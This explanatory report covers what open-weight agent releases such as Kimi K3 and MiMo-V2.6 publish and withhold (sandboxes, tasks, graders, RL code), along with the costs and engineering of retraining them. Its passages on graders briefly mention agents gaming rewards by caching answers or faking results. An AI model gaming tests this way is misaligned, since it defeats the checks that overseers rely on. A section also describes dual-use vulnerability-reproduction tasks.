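Amazon's Ergo is typical of the large releases. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and Amazon designed it for long agentic tasks. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Amazon (2026) likewise argued when it announced the model that open weights give customers control.

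### Why K2's base checkpoint matters

Moonshot released Kimi K2 as both a base and a post-trained checkpoint (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*). For the next model, described in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), it released only the post-trained checkpoint. K2's base checkpoint cannot replace the unreleased K2.5 one, because Moonshot trained K2.5 further on text and images before post-training it. Moonshot's model card for K3, *Kimi K3*, likewise describes a single finished model, which always reasons before it answers.

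A researcher who notices that an agent starts unnecessary subagents may want to know whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. With K2, the researcher can run the base and post-trained checkpoints on the same prompts and see whether the base model already does it. This comparison isn't possible with K2.5 because its base checkpoint hasn't been released.

The loss is smaller when the goal is to add a skill. The Accio Team built Occamy-1.0 from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a post-trained checkpoint. They explain in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) that it was already strong in language, reasoning and coding, so they could focus their training on carrying out long tasks reliably. A company adapting an agent to its own software would probably also start from the post-trained checkpoint, even if it had both.

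### Kimi K3 and AgentENV

Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), said the full weights would be out by 27 July. Moonshot released parts of its infrastructure with the weights, including fast attention code, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Diogenes's inventory, *Kimi K3*, which checks each component against its public page, counts six code repositories under the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences. K3 itself wrote two of them as demonstrations. Moonshot released the weights under its own, stricter licence.

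The repository most relevant to retraining is AgentENV, the sandbox platform that Moonshot used for K3's reinforcement learning. It runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Containers, which are lighter and more common, share the host machine's kernel. Moonshot's agents caused crashes and deadlocks in container-based sandboxes, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which draws on the technical report and the code. In a microVM, an agent can mount disks or start further virtual machines without touching the host's kernel.

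AgentENV has three operations that suit reinforcement learning:

- *Pause* freezes a sandbox while the model generates its next action. Waiting for the model can take up about 98% of a sandbox's life, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Moonshot's report gives 133 milliseconds for saving a sandbox's state and 49 for resuming it.
- *Fork* copies a running sandbox. A grader can then run tests in the copy, and any files it changes or processes it starts leave the agent's own sandbox as it was.
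- *Snapshot* saves the state of the machine so that an attempt can continue after a failure.

Every sandbox starts from an image, a saved disk that holds an operating system, installed programs and any files the task needs. For a repair task such as the Matplotlib bug, the image would contain the old version of the library and everything needed to run it. A large collection of images therefore reflects a lot of work preparing tasks. The project's introduction, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, reports reaching a scale of 1.5 million images in production. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that training and evaluation created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, or about 34 sandboxes per image.

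There is no sign that Moonshot published those images or the accompanying tasks and graders. The 1.5 million figure describes Moonshot's own use of the software. The installation guide from kvcache-ai sets up a plain Ubuntu system from a public registry and lists no training tasks or graders. The repository contains no RL code either. It offers an interface that a separate training program has to control. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot described how it collected its training datasets but did not release them.

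Moonshot describes some of its graders. In one set of tasks, the agent must speed up code for graphics chips. The grader compares the result with an expert's version for correctness and speed, and penalises tricks such as storing the answers to earlier inputs. In web development tasks, the agent earns no reward if the project fails to build or if it fakes the result. An outsider can imitate these rules, but would have to write the tasks, collect the expert solutions and rediscover the remaining loopholes.

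The release also omits some of the intermediate models that Moonshot trained. Reinforcement learning produced nine models, one for each pairing of three domains (general, agentic and coding) with three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then distilled these nine teachers into one final model by having it attempt tasks itself and rewarding it, at each token, for agreeing with the teacher that matched the task. The model card describes only the final model. An outside developer therefore could not improve just the coding teachers and repeat the distillation.

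Even a published component can be incomplete. FlashKDA, one of the six repositories, speeds up K3's unusual attention layers, but its public version covers only the forward pass, in which a model turns inputs into outputs. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, and Moonshot did not release its fast version of that. A separate open-source library also implements these attention layers, so outsiders can probably still train them, but more slowly.

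AgentENV is still very useful to anyone who trains agents. Open Source For You reports that it carries the MIT licence, and programs written for E2B, a commercial sandbox service, can use it without changes. Setting it up on a single machine takes only an installation script. Support for running it across many machines is less finished. According to MarkTechPost's *Kimi AI and kvcache-ai Open Sources ‘AgentENV’*, the documentation describes that part of the control software as a prototype. Because the platform does not depend on K3, it may be most useful to people training much smaller models.

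### The MiMo-V2.6 release package

Xiaomi's release is close to the reverse of Moonshot's. It includes tasks, verifiers and RL code, but its small model differs greatly in size from the two that Xiaomi trained in its main run. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi lists these components:

- MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Xiaomi made it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens of data that MiMo generated, of which 27.2 billion counted towards the training objective.
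- About 7,000 tasks with verifiers, and another 1,000 or so in music generation.
- A complete framework for reinforcement learning.
- A set of "mini-harnesses", simple harnesses whose prompts, tools and memory handling an outsider can recombine.
- A public log of the main training run.

The list does not include the weights of the Pro and Flash models, or the 77.4 billion tokens used for distillation. Outsiders therefore receive a small model already trained on MiMo's behaviour, and cannot remove a bad example from the recordings and repeat the distillation.

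The 7,000 released tasks are few compared with the main run, which used 1,568 prompts per step. They would fill about four and a half steps. Over the 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline, the run used about 47,000 prompts, counting any repeats. The next table divides that total by Xiaomi's stated mix and compares it with the released tasks. The categories match only roughly, since "coding" in the main run also includes competitive programming.

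| Domain | Share of the main run | Prompts over 30 steps | Released tasks | Released tasks as a share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | 32,000 | 3,000 | 9% |
| Visual design | 13% | 6,100 | 2,000 | 33% |
| General tool use | 12% | 5,600 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Cybersecurity | 4% | 1,900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| Following long contexts | 3% | 1,400 | – | – |

Xiaomi shared the least in coding, the area where it had invested the most. It may have had little choice, because some of its coding tasks came from employees' requests and commercial vendors, and those are harder to publish than bug reports from GitHub.

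Xiaomi also does not list two of the main run's graders among the open components. The released coding tasks use ordinary tests, but the main run also used the grader model that ranks passing attempts. For office tasks, the main run used a version of MiMo-V2.6 as the judge. An outsider can substitute another language model for either grader, but its scores will differ, and the agent will learn whatever behaviour those scores reward.

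The tasks also suit a small model better than a large one. Before reinforcement learning, the 9B model solved 51.6% of a test set drawn from the same distribution as the coding tasks, which is a suitable difficulty for training. A model as strong as K3 would probably solve many of these tasks on every attempt. An outsider could therefore combine Moonshot's weights with Xiaomi's tasks, but many of the tasks would probably be too easy to improve the model.

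For research, the package is still more useful than a much larger model alone. A university group can change one part of the method, retrain the 9B model and compare its result with Xiaomi's baseline. Xiaomi's own experiments with the 9B model, described in a later section, show that the tasks work for training. The log of the main run shows when training stalled and which failures forced a restart, information that developers of large models rarely publish.

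### Occamy and Dressage

The Accio Team released the weights of Occamy-1.0, part of its training data, and Dressage, the open version of the RL infrastructure used to train the model. The full set of SFT recordings held about 15,000 attempts and 403 million tokens. The team does not specify in its summary whether the released data consists of recordings, practice tasks or both.

Dressage addresses a problem with training an agent through somebody else's harness. The training objective requires the exact tokens the model produced and their probabilities, but a harness normally keeps only readable text. Turning that text back into tokens can give a different sequence, because the same words can sometimes be split in more than one way. The harness may also drop part of the conversation or reformat earlier messages.

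The software therefore places a relay between the harness and the model. The process has four steps:

1. The harness sends the model a request, and the relay records the input tokens.
2. The model answers, and the relay records the output tokens, their probabilities when training needs them, and the version of the model that produced them.
3. If the harness only adds to the conversation, the next request continues the same segment of the record. If it replaces earlier messages with a summary or deletes some of them, a new segment begins, though the task and its files carry on as before.
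4. At the end, the system joins all the segments to one final score. An attempt whose records do not match goes into quarantine and plays no part in training.

The team ran Occamy under three harnesses this way. Because the relay works at the model's boundary, people training other open-weight agents can use the same approach.

The release is not the complete system. The Accio Team warns that the public version may omit services and settings specific to its own deployment. The team's data pipeline also depends on practice tasks with files, tools and hidden grading rules. Without such tasks, a developer with Dressage has working software but nothing for the agent to practise on, which is roughly the position of someone who has installed AgentENV.

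### Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3

Two developers have published more. With Olmo 3, Ai2 released data for pretraining and post-training, the code for both, and intermediate checkpoints, so an outsider can restart training from one of those checkpoints.

Olmo 3 is a less complete example of agent training. Its reinforcement learning concentrates on mathematics, coding problems, following instructions and chat, where the model usually gives one answer and a program or another model grades it. That needs far less infrastructure than a hundred-step task in a resettable computer environment. Olmo 3 shows that a developer can open the whole pipeline of a capable language model, but it gives little evidence of how hard it would be to publish a million sandbox images.

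NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with about 30 billion parameters, comes closer to an open agent pipeline. NVIDIA published base and post-trained checkpoints, training recipes, much of the data and a collection of environments. The environments run on NeMo Gym, software that separates the task, its tools and its verifier from the program that updates the weights. NVIDIA's documentation covers several training frameworks besides its own, including TRL and Unsloth, so an outsider can use the environments to train another developer's model.

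The Ai2 and NVIDIA releases show that opening a pipeline is practical, but not whether it would make commercial sense for a company that earns its money from the model. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute. NVIDIA sells the chips used for training, so it plausibly gains when more people train models.

### The market for environments

Environments have become a product in their own right. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an introduction to the subject, describes the field's shift from collecting fixed datasets to building environments. A developer that has used up its good tasks cannot replace them by copying more text from the web.

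Xiaomi bought some of its coding tasks from vendors and took others from public collections, including one by Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training infrastructure. Vendors in this market include Mercor, which recruits professionals to create training data, and Fleet AI, which builds practice environments for agents. A vendor can sell the same environment to several developers, as long as none of them gives it away.

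Amazon sells a related service, Nova Forge, which gives customers checkpoints from the pretraining, middle and post-training stages of its closed Nova models and lets them blend their own data with Amazon's curated data. Training open-weight models without their original data can damage abilities they already have (Sun, 2025), and Nova Forge is meant to avoid this problem. Customers can also bring their own environments, or "gyms", for reinforcement learning.

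A company with Ergo's weights can customise the model, but Ergo's release does not appear to include several of the materials that Nova Forge customers pay for, including early checkpoints and curated data. Amazon has not cited these sales as a reason for limiting what it publishes with Ergo, but a developer who releases such materials for free may be giving up income.

### Why developers withhold the rest

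Developers seldom explain what they leave out. The Accio Team's remark about deployment-specific services is one of the few direct statements. NVIDIA made another when it introduced Nemotron 3 and promised to release the data it has the right to redistribute, which implies that it withheld other data because it lacked that right. Most other explanations are inferences from how developers build their tasks and what they publish.

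**Internal services (stated).** Training software often relies on a company's own storage, scheduling system and network. The Accio Team still separated out a public core, and AgentENV shows that even storage and sandbox control can use standard interfaces. Reliance on internal services explains a delay or a few missing parts better than it explains a wholly closed system.

**Rights held by others (partly stated).** NVIDIA's remark concerns data. Xiaomi says it licensed tasks from vendors, and its contracts probably forbid publication, but that is an inference. Images raise a similar problem, because each contains copies of many programs, and permission to run a program does not always include permission to distribute it. For open-source projects, the developer can easily avoid this by publishing the repository's address, the version number and a script that builds the image, and letting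 outsiders download the rest.

**Private material (inferred).** Xiaomi turned requests from its employees' daily work into tasks, and Moonshot bases some internal tests on patterns in how people use its agents. Such material can reveal a firm's plans or a customer's affairs even with the names removed. Developers could publish synthetic versions, but they would have to check that no private details remained. Xiaomi already builds imaginary workplaces for training.

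**Graders that lose value in public (stated for tests, inferred for training).** Amazon keeps a set of tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design, out of Ergo's training data because it considers them the most objective measure of the model. That argument is sound for test tasks but weaker for training tasks, which the developer has already used to train the model. Publishing training tasks can still reduce their value, because solutions posted online can end up in the next model's pretraining data, and that model might then recall an answer instead of working it out.

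**Dual-use tasks (inferred).** An environment that trains an agent to find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Xiaomi describes reproducing known flaws as a basic offensive skill needed to build working attacks. Yet it published about 1,000 such tasks, a larger share of its tasks in that domain than in any other. The flaws came from a public programme that tests open-source software, so an attacker could already look them up. Developers have a stronger reason to withhold tasks in which an agent builds a complete attack.

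**The work of preparing a usable release (inferred).** A task that works inside a company may fail elsewhere because a file is missing, and an unnoticed hidden solution can spoil it for training. Zarov and colleagues still found such solutions in Xiaomi's released coding tasks after the company had repeatedly searched for them. Checking and repairing hundreds of thousands of tasks could take an enormous amount of work. A developer could publish them with a warning and let others repair them, at some risk to its reputation.

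**Competitive value (inferred).** Good tasks are expensive to make and easy to copy, and a rival can use them on any model within days. Sandbox software is also expensive, but a rival that has it still needs tasks to run in it. This fits well with Moonshot's decision to release general infrastructure but keep the material that shaped K3's behaviour. It also fits the small share of coding tasks in Xiaomi's release. However, Xiaomi published several thousand tasks and its RL framework, so competition does not lead every developer to keep everything.

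These reasons do not all apply to the same tasks. Contracts and privacy can justify withholding what a developer bought from vendors or took from its staff. They are much weaker reasons for withholding tasks made from public GitHub repositories, since a link and a build script would often be enough to share them. Competition and labour are likelier explanations there. Labour alone is not very convincing for a company with the staff to write installation guides and documentation for a platform like AgentENV, though preparing one platform is certainly less work than checking a million images.

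### The case for publishing

Xiaomi says it made its release because researchers need a shared and reproducible baseline. At present, two groups may report different results because they used different tasks, harnesses or starting models, so a reader cannot tell whether one method is better. Starting from the same 9B model and the same tasks makes their methods easier to compare. Moonshot expresses a broader hope in the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the full weights will help research and speed up adoption. However, weights alone do not give researchers a common way to test training methods.

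Publishing tasks also lets outsiders check them for faults. Zarov and colleagues could find the leaks in Xiaomi's tasks only because Xiaomi had released them. A private collection may have just as many faults, but its owner has to rely on its own staff to find them. Xiaomi can repair the published tasks and use what it learns in its next run. The findings also help other developers, many of whom mine the same kinds of repository and are likely to make the same mistakes.

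Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, argue for sharing agent environments, and introduced a hub for them, OpenEnv, in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). They say that open tools for large-scale training already exist, and that progress now depends on the developers who will build agents with them. A shared format lets one developer's environment work with another's training code. It should also define exactly which tools and credentials an agent may use, which makes the environment easier to control.

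According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, the project's technical committee includes the commercial firms NVIDIA, Microsoft, Prime Intellect, Mercor and Fleet AI. An open hub with a common format can help companies that sell environments, because customers can plug in a purchased environment without rewriting their training software. These companies can support the standard without publishing any tasks.

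The hub could therefore succeed in two ways. If developers contribute difficult tasks with reliable verifiers, outsiders will be able to train strong agents that they previously could not. If developers contribute mainly software and simple examples, while the best tasks stay private or are sold, outsiders will find it easier to connect an environment to a model but no easier to obtain a good environment. Moonshot's release followed the second pattern. Xiaomi's followed the first on a small scale, with tasks that suit a 9-billion-parameter model better than the strongest open-weight agents.

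## What stands between downloading weights and training them?

Someone who has a downloaded model and suitable tasks still needs software that can train that model. This was still a serious obstacle for the largest open-weight models in March 2026, when Workshop Labs, which builds training infrastructure, tried to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking with public tools.

### Workshop Labs' attempt

The company chose an easy goal, SFT on examples of a speaking style, and a single machine with eight H200 chips. The model's files take up 594 GB, so they fit in the chips' combined 1,128 GB of memory. Training the model was harder because Moonshot had released the weights in a 4-bit form that ordinary training code cannot update, and the public code for the model could not train its routers. Training also takes far more memory than holding the weights.

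Workshop Labs worked around the faults one at a time until the model trained at 364 tokens a second, with its expert weights left untrained. Each token cost 6 to 9 times as much as on a commercial training service. It then gave up on the public tools and decided to write its own code.

A member of the team, posting as addiefoote8 on Hacker News, says they then took prime-rl, Prime Intellect's open RL framework, added Kimi K2 Thinking to it and checked the result against Moonshot's own service. The framework's usual way of splitting a model across chips worked poorly for this one, so they added expert parallelism, in which each chip holds some of the experts and receives the tokens meant for them. This and other changes raised the new code's speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second on one machine with eight H200s.

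Fireworks AI, which hosts open models and trains them for customers, charges $8 an hour for an H200, or $64 an hour for eight. At that price, a million tokens cost about $49 at 364 tokens a second (46 minutes) and $2.67 at 6,660 tokens a second (two and a half minutes). For comparison, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $4.84 per million training tokens for the similarly large Kimi K2.6 on Tinker, the company's hosted training service.

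The experiment is weak evidence that outsiders cannot train such models. Critics called the faults ordinary engineering problems, and Workshop Labs' own success on the same kind of machine supports that view. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that the public tools were poor. But SFT on a speaking style is about the easiest kind of training. It needs no sandboxes, rewards or fresh rollouts, so an outsider who wanted to run RL would have met these faults and several more.

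### Weights in 4-bit form

Storing weights as 4-bit numbers means rounding each to the nearest of 16 levels. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* reports that this roughly doubled the model's output speed and cut its files to 594 GB, from 1 TB for an earlier K2 model. Moonshot kept the weights in full precision during fine-tuning, simulating the rounding so that the model would learn to tolerate it, but released the rounded version to outsiders.

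Rounded weights are hard to train because each update is tiny compared with the gap between the levels they are rounded to. Suppose the levels are 0.01 apart and one training step should move a weight by 0.00001. Rounding to the nearest level after each step restores the old value, so the weight does not move even after a thousand steps. The same changes to a precise copy of the weight would add up to 0.01, a full level.

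One remedy is to unpack all the 4-bit weights into 16-bit numbers, which takes 2 TB for a trillion parameters, nearly twice the memory of eight H200s. The other is to train a LoRA adapter on top of the 4-bit weights. The training software must then unpack each layer's weights when it needs them and discard the copy afterwards, and somebody has to write that code for the format the developer used.

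### Routers and experts

The code that developers publish with a model is often meant for running it and may lack what training requires. A typical gap is support for training the router, which scores every expert for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. No gradient passes through that choice, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the choice unchanged. Training code normally treats the chosen experts as fixed and adjusts the router through the weight each one gets in the layer's output.

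An outsider may not need to train the router, which Xiaomi deliberately froze in the MiMo-V2.6 run. Leaving the experts untrained is a greater loss. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026), an account of full fine-tuning by the company Applied Compute, reports that routed experts make up about 49 billion of the 104 billion parameters used for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so all the experts together hold roughly 2.7 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model. Training the remaining 2% may be enough to change a model's speaking style, but it is probably not enough to teach an agent difficult new work.

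### Memory for full training

Training all of a model's weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The Adam optimiser accounts for half of this because it stores two running averages for each weight to calculate how far to move it.

| What the trainer stores | Bytes per parameter | For a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
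| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

Sixteen terabytes would fill the memory of 114 H200s, which takes fifteen eight-GPU machines. That total excludes activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. Activations grow with the length of the text, so they are large for agents, which work through long texts. When Feng and Bertoncini trained K3 on about 100,000 tokens per chip, a plain implementation of one function in the expert layers would have stored over 100 GB on each chip. They rewrote the function to use about 90 GB less.

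Engineers can also shrink the rest. Applied Compute stores the two averages in 16 bits, keeps most of the optimiser's data in the machines' ordinary memory, and processes gradients in pieces to avoid holding a second full set there. A training checkpoint for K3 is still about 28 TB and would take 75 to 90 minutes to write to a shared file system at the usual speed. Fireworks AI trains all the weights of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on 64 B200 chips, which cost about $20,000 a day at the company's list price of $13 per chip-hour.

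### What LoRA saves and gives up

To a weight matrix *W*, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

where *x* is the layer's input and *y* its output (implementations also multiply the second term by a constant). If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*. The rank, *r*, is a small number that the user picks. Only *A* and *B* change in training, and together they are called an adapter.

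A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, *A* and *B* hold 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 weights, one sixty-fourth as many. If the same ratio held across a trillion-parameter model, the adapter would have about 16 billion parameters and need 250 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Adding the 594 GB of fixed 4-bit weights brings the total to 844 GB. One machine with eight H200s can hold that, with about 280 GB left for activations.

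However, LoRA limits the change to each matrix to at most *r* independent directions. How much this matters is disputed, mostly by companies that sell training. Thinking Machines, whose *Tinker* service offers only LoRA, says on the service's page that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with the right setup. Fireworks AI sells both, and says LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Its *Make Kimi K3 Yours* (2026) recommends LoRA adapters for tone, format, a new objective or a tool-using loop, and full fine-tuning for many unrelated tasks at once, broad distillation or a new language.

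Adapters may work better for RL than their size suggests, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. Even the 750,000 or so attempts in Xiaomi's published timeline would supply under a million bits, while the adapter above has billions of parameters. Capacity is therefore probably not the limit, though an adapter might still learn more slowly or less reliably. Fireworks' own demonstrations are too easy to settle the question. With a LoRA adapter, K3 learned to cross a small grid without stepping in holes, improving from about half of runs to almost all of them.

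### When the trainer and the generator disagree

RL adds a problem that SFT does not have. It normally uses one program to generate attempts quickly and another to compute updates. Both use the same weights and formulas, but they produce slightly different probabilities because they can add numbers in different orders and computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first.

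In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, such errors mostly stay small. In a mixture-of-experts model they can change which experts do the work. Suppose a router picks the best two of three experts, and two of them are almost tied:

| Program | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 3.000 | 2.001 | 2.000 | A and B |
| Trainer | 3.000 | 2.000 | 2.001 | A and C |

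The layer weights each chosen expert by the exponential of its score, so A contributes 73% of the output and the runner-up 27%. A difference of 0.001 in the scores has therefore changed which expert supplies that 27%.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model's routers choose different experts in training than in generation. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, a common generator, then ran the same text through Megatron, a common trainer. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

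The disagreement corrupts the update in two ways. First, the training objective multiplies each token's influence by the importance ratio. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trainer, using expert C, computes 0.3, the ratio is 3 even though no weight has changed. The token then counts three times as much as it should, and a mask like Xiaomi's would not exclude it. Second, the update adjusts expert C, which had no part in the attempt, and leaves expert B, which was used, unchanged. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, training with ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120.

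Their repair, rollout routing replay, has three steps:

1. While the model writes an attempt, the generator records which experts each router chose for each token.
2. The trainer receives this record along with the tokens, and uses the recorded experts in place of its own choice.
3. It still computes the experts' scores itself, and weights the recorded experts by those scores.

In symbols, expert *i* gets the weight

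gᵢ = Iᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the trainer's score for the expert and Iᵢ is 1 if the generator chose it and 0 otherwise. In the example, the trainer now uses A and B, and B's weight differs from the generator's by only 0.0002. Because the scores are the trainer's own, gradients can still reach the router.

Replay halved the measured divergence between the two programs, to nearly the level of a dense model, and cut the number of tokens with large discrepancies by a factor of ten, but it made training 3.45% slower. The record can grow large. In K3, which has 92 expert layers and chooses 16 experts in each, it contains 1,472 entries per token, or about 300 MB for an attempt of 100,000 tokens at two bytes per entry.

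Other developers have adopted the method, but evidence on how much it matters is mixed. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for keeping RL stable in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Relax* (2026), a paper on another training system, replay cut the mismatch by about 38% on both systems tested, but rewards rose equally well without it. Replay may mainly help runs that would otherwise break down. It also has a drawback when the weights have changed since the attempt began. According to *PR2* (2026), holding the trainer to old expert choices can keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated router would pick.

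Some mismatches come from bugs. When generators load K3, they multiply two sets of its weights together and store the product to save time. Feng and Bertoncini found that this stored product didn't change when the trainer sent new weights during RL, which corrupted their rollouts without producing an error message. The rollouts came from a model slightly different from the one the trainer was updating.

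### Open software in late 2026

Outsiders no longer have to write all of this themselves. Besides prime-rl, the main open RL frameworks include verl (which began at ByteDance), slime (from the developers of the GLM models) and SkyRL (from the University of California, Berkeley). The company RadixArk builds Miles on top of slime, with well-documented support for the largest models. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on coding tasks in a terminal, using 64 GB300 chips. The median step took 263 seconds and would cost about $94 at Fireworks' rate of $20 per chip-hour.

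Miles could also train Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour RL run, again on 64 GB300s, that trained a LoRA adapter over the 4-bit weights as Moonshot released them. The generator needed up to 225 GiB on each chip and the trainer about 155 GiB. Together they exceeded the 277 GiB available, so the run alternated between them. The model went from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30 on a mathematics competition. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner. The run shows that the software works on a model of this size, but it used single-answer problems and so did not test any of the infrastructure for long agentic tasks.

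That machinery has improved too. Besides Moonshot's AgentENV, outsiders can use Orchard, an open sandbox service that runs on ordinary rented servers. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate that running 128 sandboxes for ten days costs $3,362, or $673 on spare capacity that the cloud provider may withdraw, compared with $7,078 on the hosted services E2B and Daytona.

Large training runs may need more than a hosted sandbox service offers. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon outgrew the company's own hosted sandboxes, which came in one size, did not accept custom task images and by default allowed 1,000 sessions at once. The team built a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and plans to open most of the code. It also found that 15 of 500 reference solutions to a standard set of coding tasks passed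 or failed depending on how the sandbox was set up, in 11 cases because of blocked network access. An outsider who runs published tasks in a different sandbox may therefore train on different rewards without noticing.

### Hosted training and its price

Hosted services manage the chips and the training software. On Tinker, the customer writes a training loop that requests attempts from the service, scores them, sends them back so that the service can compute gradients, and then triggers an update to the weights. Fireworks works much the same way. Cursor trained on Fireworks when it built a coding model from Kimi K2.5, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

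Both companies offer models of the largest open size. The table gives their list prices for LoRA training, per million tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Service | Longest context | Training | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Tinker | 256K | $32.00 | $25.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Fireworks | 192K | $32.55 | $27.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Tinker | 128K | $15.40 | $5.49 |
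| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Both | 256K | $14.58 | $12.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 552 billion | Both | 256K | $4.98 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | Tinker | 64K | $1.46 | $0.81 |

Fireworks prices a small RL run on K3, with 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens, at about $65. Agentic runs are much larger. A modest one might have 32 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. Each attempt would take 50 turns and grow to 50,000 tokens, of which the model would write 10,000. The model has to process the whole conversation so far at each turn. Tinker charges a reduced rate for any of that text still in its cache.

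| Charge on Tinker | Tokens per step | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 12.8 million | $410 | $19 |
| Rereading the conversation from the cache | 320 million | $384 | $19 |
| Reading new tool results | 10.2 million | $61 | $3 |
| Generating | 2.6 million | $64 | $2 |
| Total per step | | $919 | $43 |

A hundred training steps would cost about $92,000 on the large model and $4,300 on the small one, excluding the cost of sandboxes and any grader model. A start-up or a well-funded laboratory can pay the larger sum once or twice. Few university groups could afford the repeated runs needed to compare methods carefully.

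### Does a hosted service remove the obstacle?

A hosted training service removes the engineering for most customers. They don't have to unpack 4-bit weights, divide a model among chips or, on Fireworks, build router replay. They also keep the result, since Thinking Machines lets them download any saved checkpoint. According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training* page, customers' graders and environments can stay on their own machines, and adapters come in a standard format. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, but anyone can download that model too.

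Customers come to depend on the provider's choice of models and methods. Tinker retired Kimi K2 Thinking in June 2026 and Kimi K2.5 in July, about six months after Moonshot released K2.5. Architect Labs, which used Tinker to train K2.5 to write chip designs, can keep running its adapter elsewhere but can no longer train it further on Tinker. Someone who wants to change all the weights cannot use Tinker and has to rent dedicated chips from Fireworks or go to a company such as Applied Compute.

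This dependence is milder than dependence on the developer of a closed model. Fireworks' cheaper service accepts programs written for Tinker, so customers can switch between the two when both offer the model they need. Anyone who can rent 64 chips can also use Miles instead. Because the weights are open, customers keep access to the model even if a provider drops it or raises its prices, though training may become slower and more expensive.

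A hosted service doesn't solve the shortage of tasks. For RL, Fireworks asks customers to supply prompts and a way to score the results, and advises that fewer than 100 prompts are often enough. That is plausible for a narrow behaviour, such as using one tool correctly, but an outsider who wants to improve an agent across several fields, as Xiaomi did, still has to find, build or buy thousands of tasks.

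## Have outsiders made released agents more capable?

Outsiders have made released agents better at particular kinds of work, above all coding. An outsider here is anyone other than the developer of the starting checkpoint, including wealthy companies and university groups. Companies that sell coding tools have improved models of more than a trillion parameters, and research groups have improved models of 8 to 32 billion. The size of the improvements is harder to establish, because nearly every group measured its own model, often on its own test and in the harness it had used for training.

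### Coding models with more than a trillion parameters

The largest of these models is SWE-2, which Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released in September 2026. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the model is built on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot had already trained extensively with RL on agentic coding. Cognition then trained it further with RL. Two months earlier, it had done the same with an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, to make SWE-1.7. The table shows both steps, with scores in per cent. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real bugs from projects in several programming languages.

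| Test | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Gain | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.3 | 12.2 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 8.8 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 | 4.3 | – | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | – | – | 68.5 | 73.0 | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | – | – | 21.5 | 27.3 | 5.8 |

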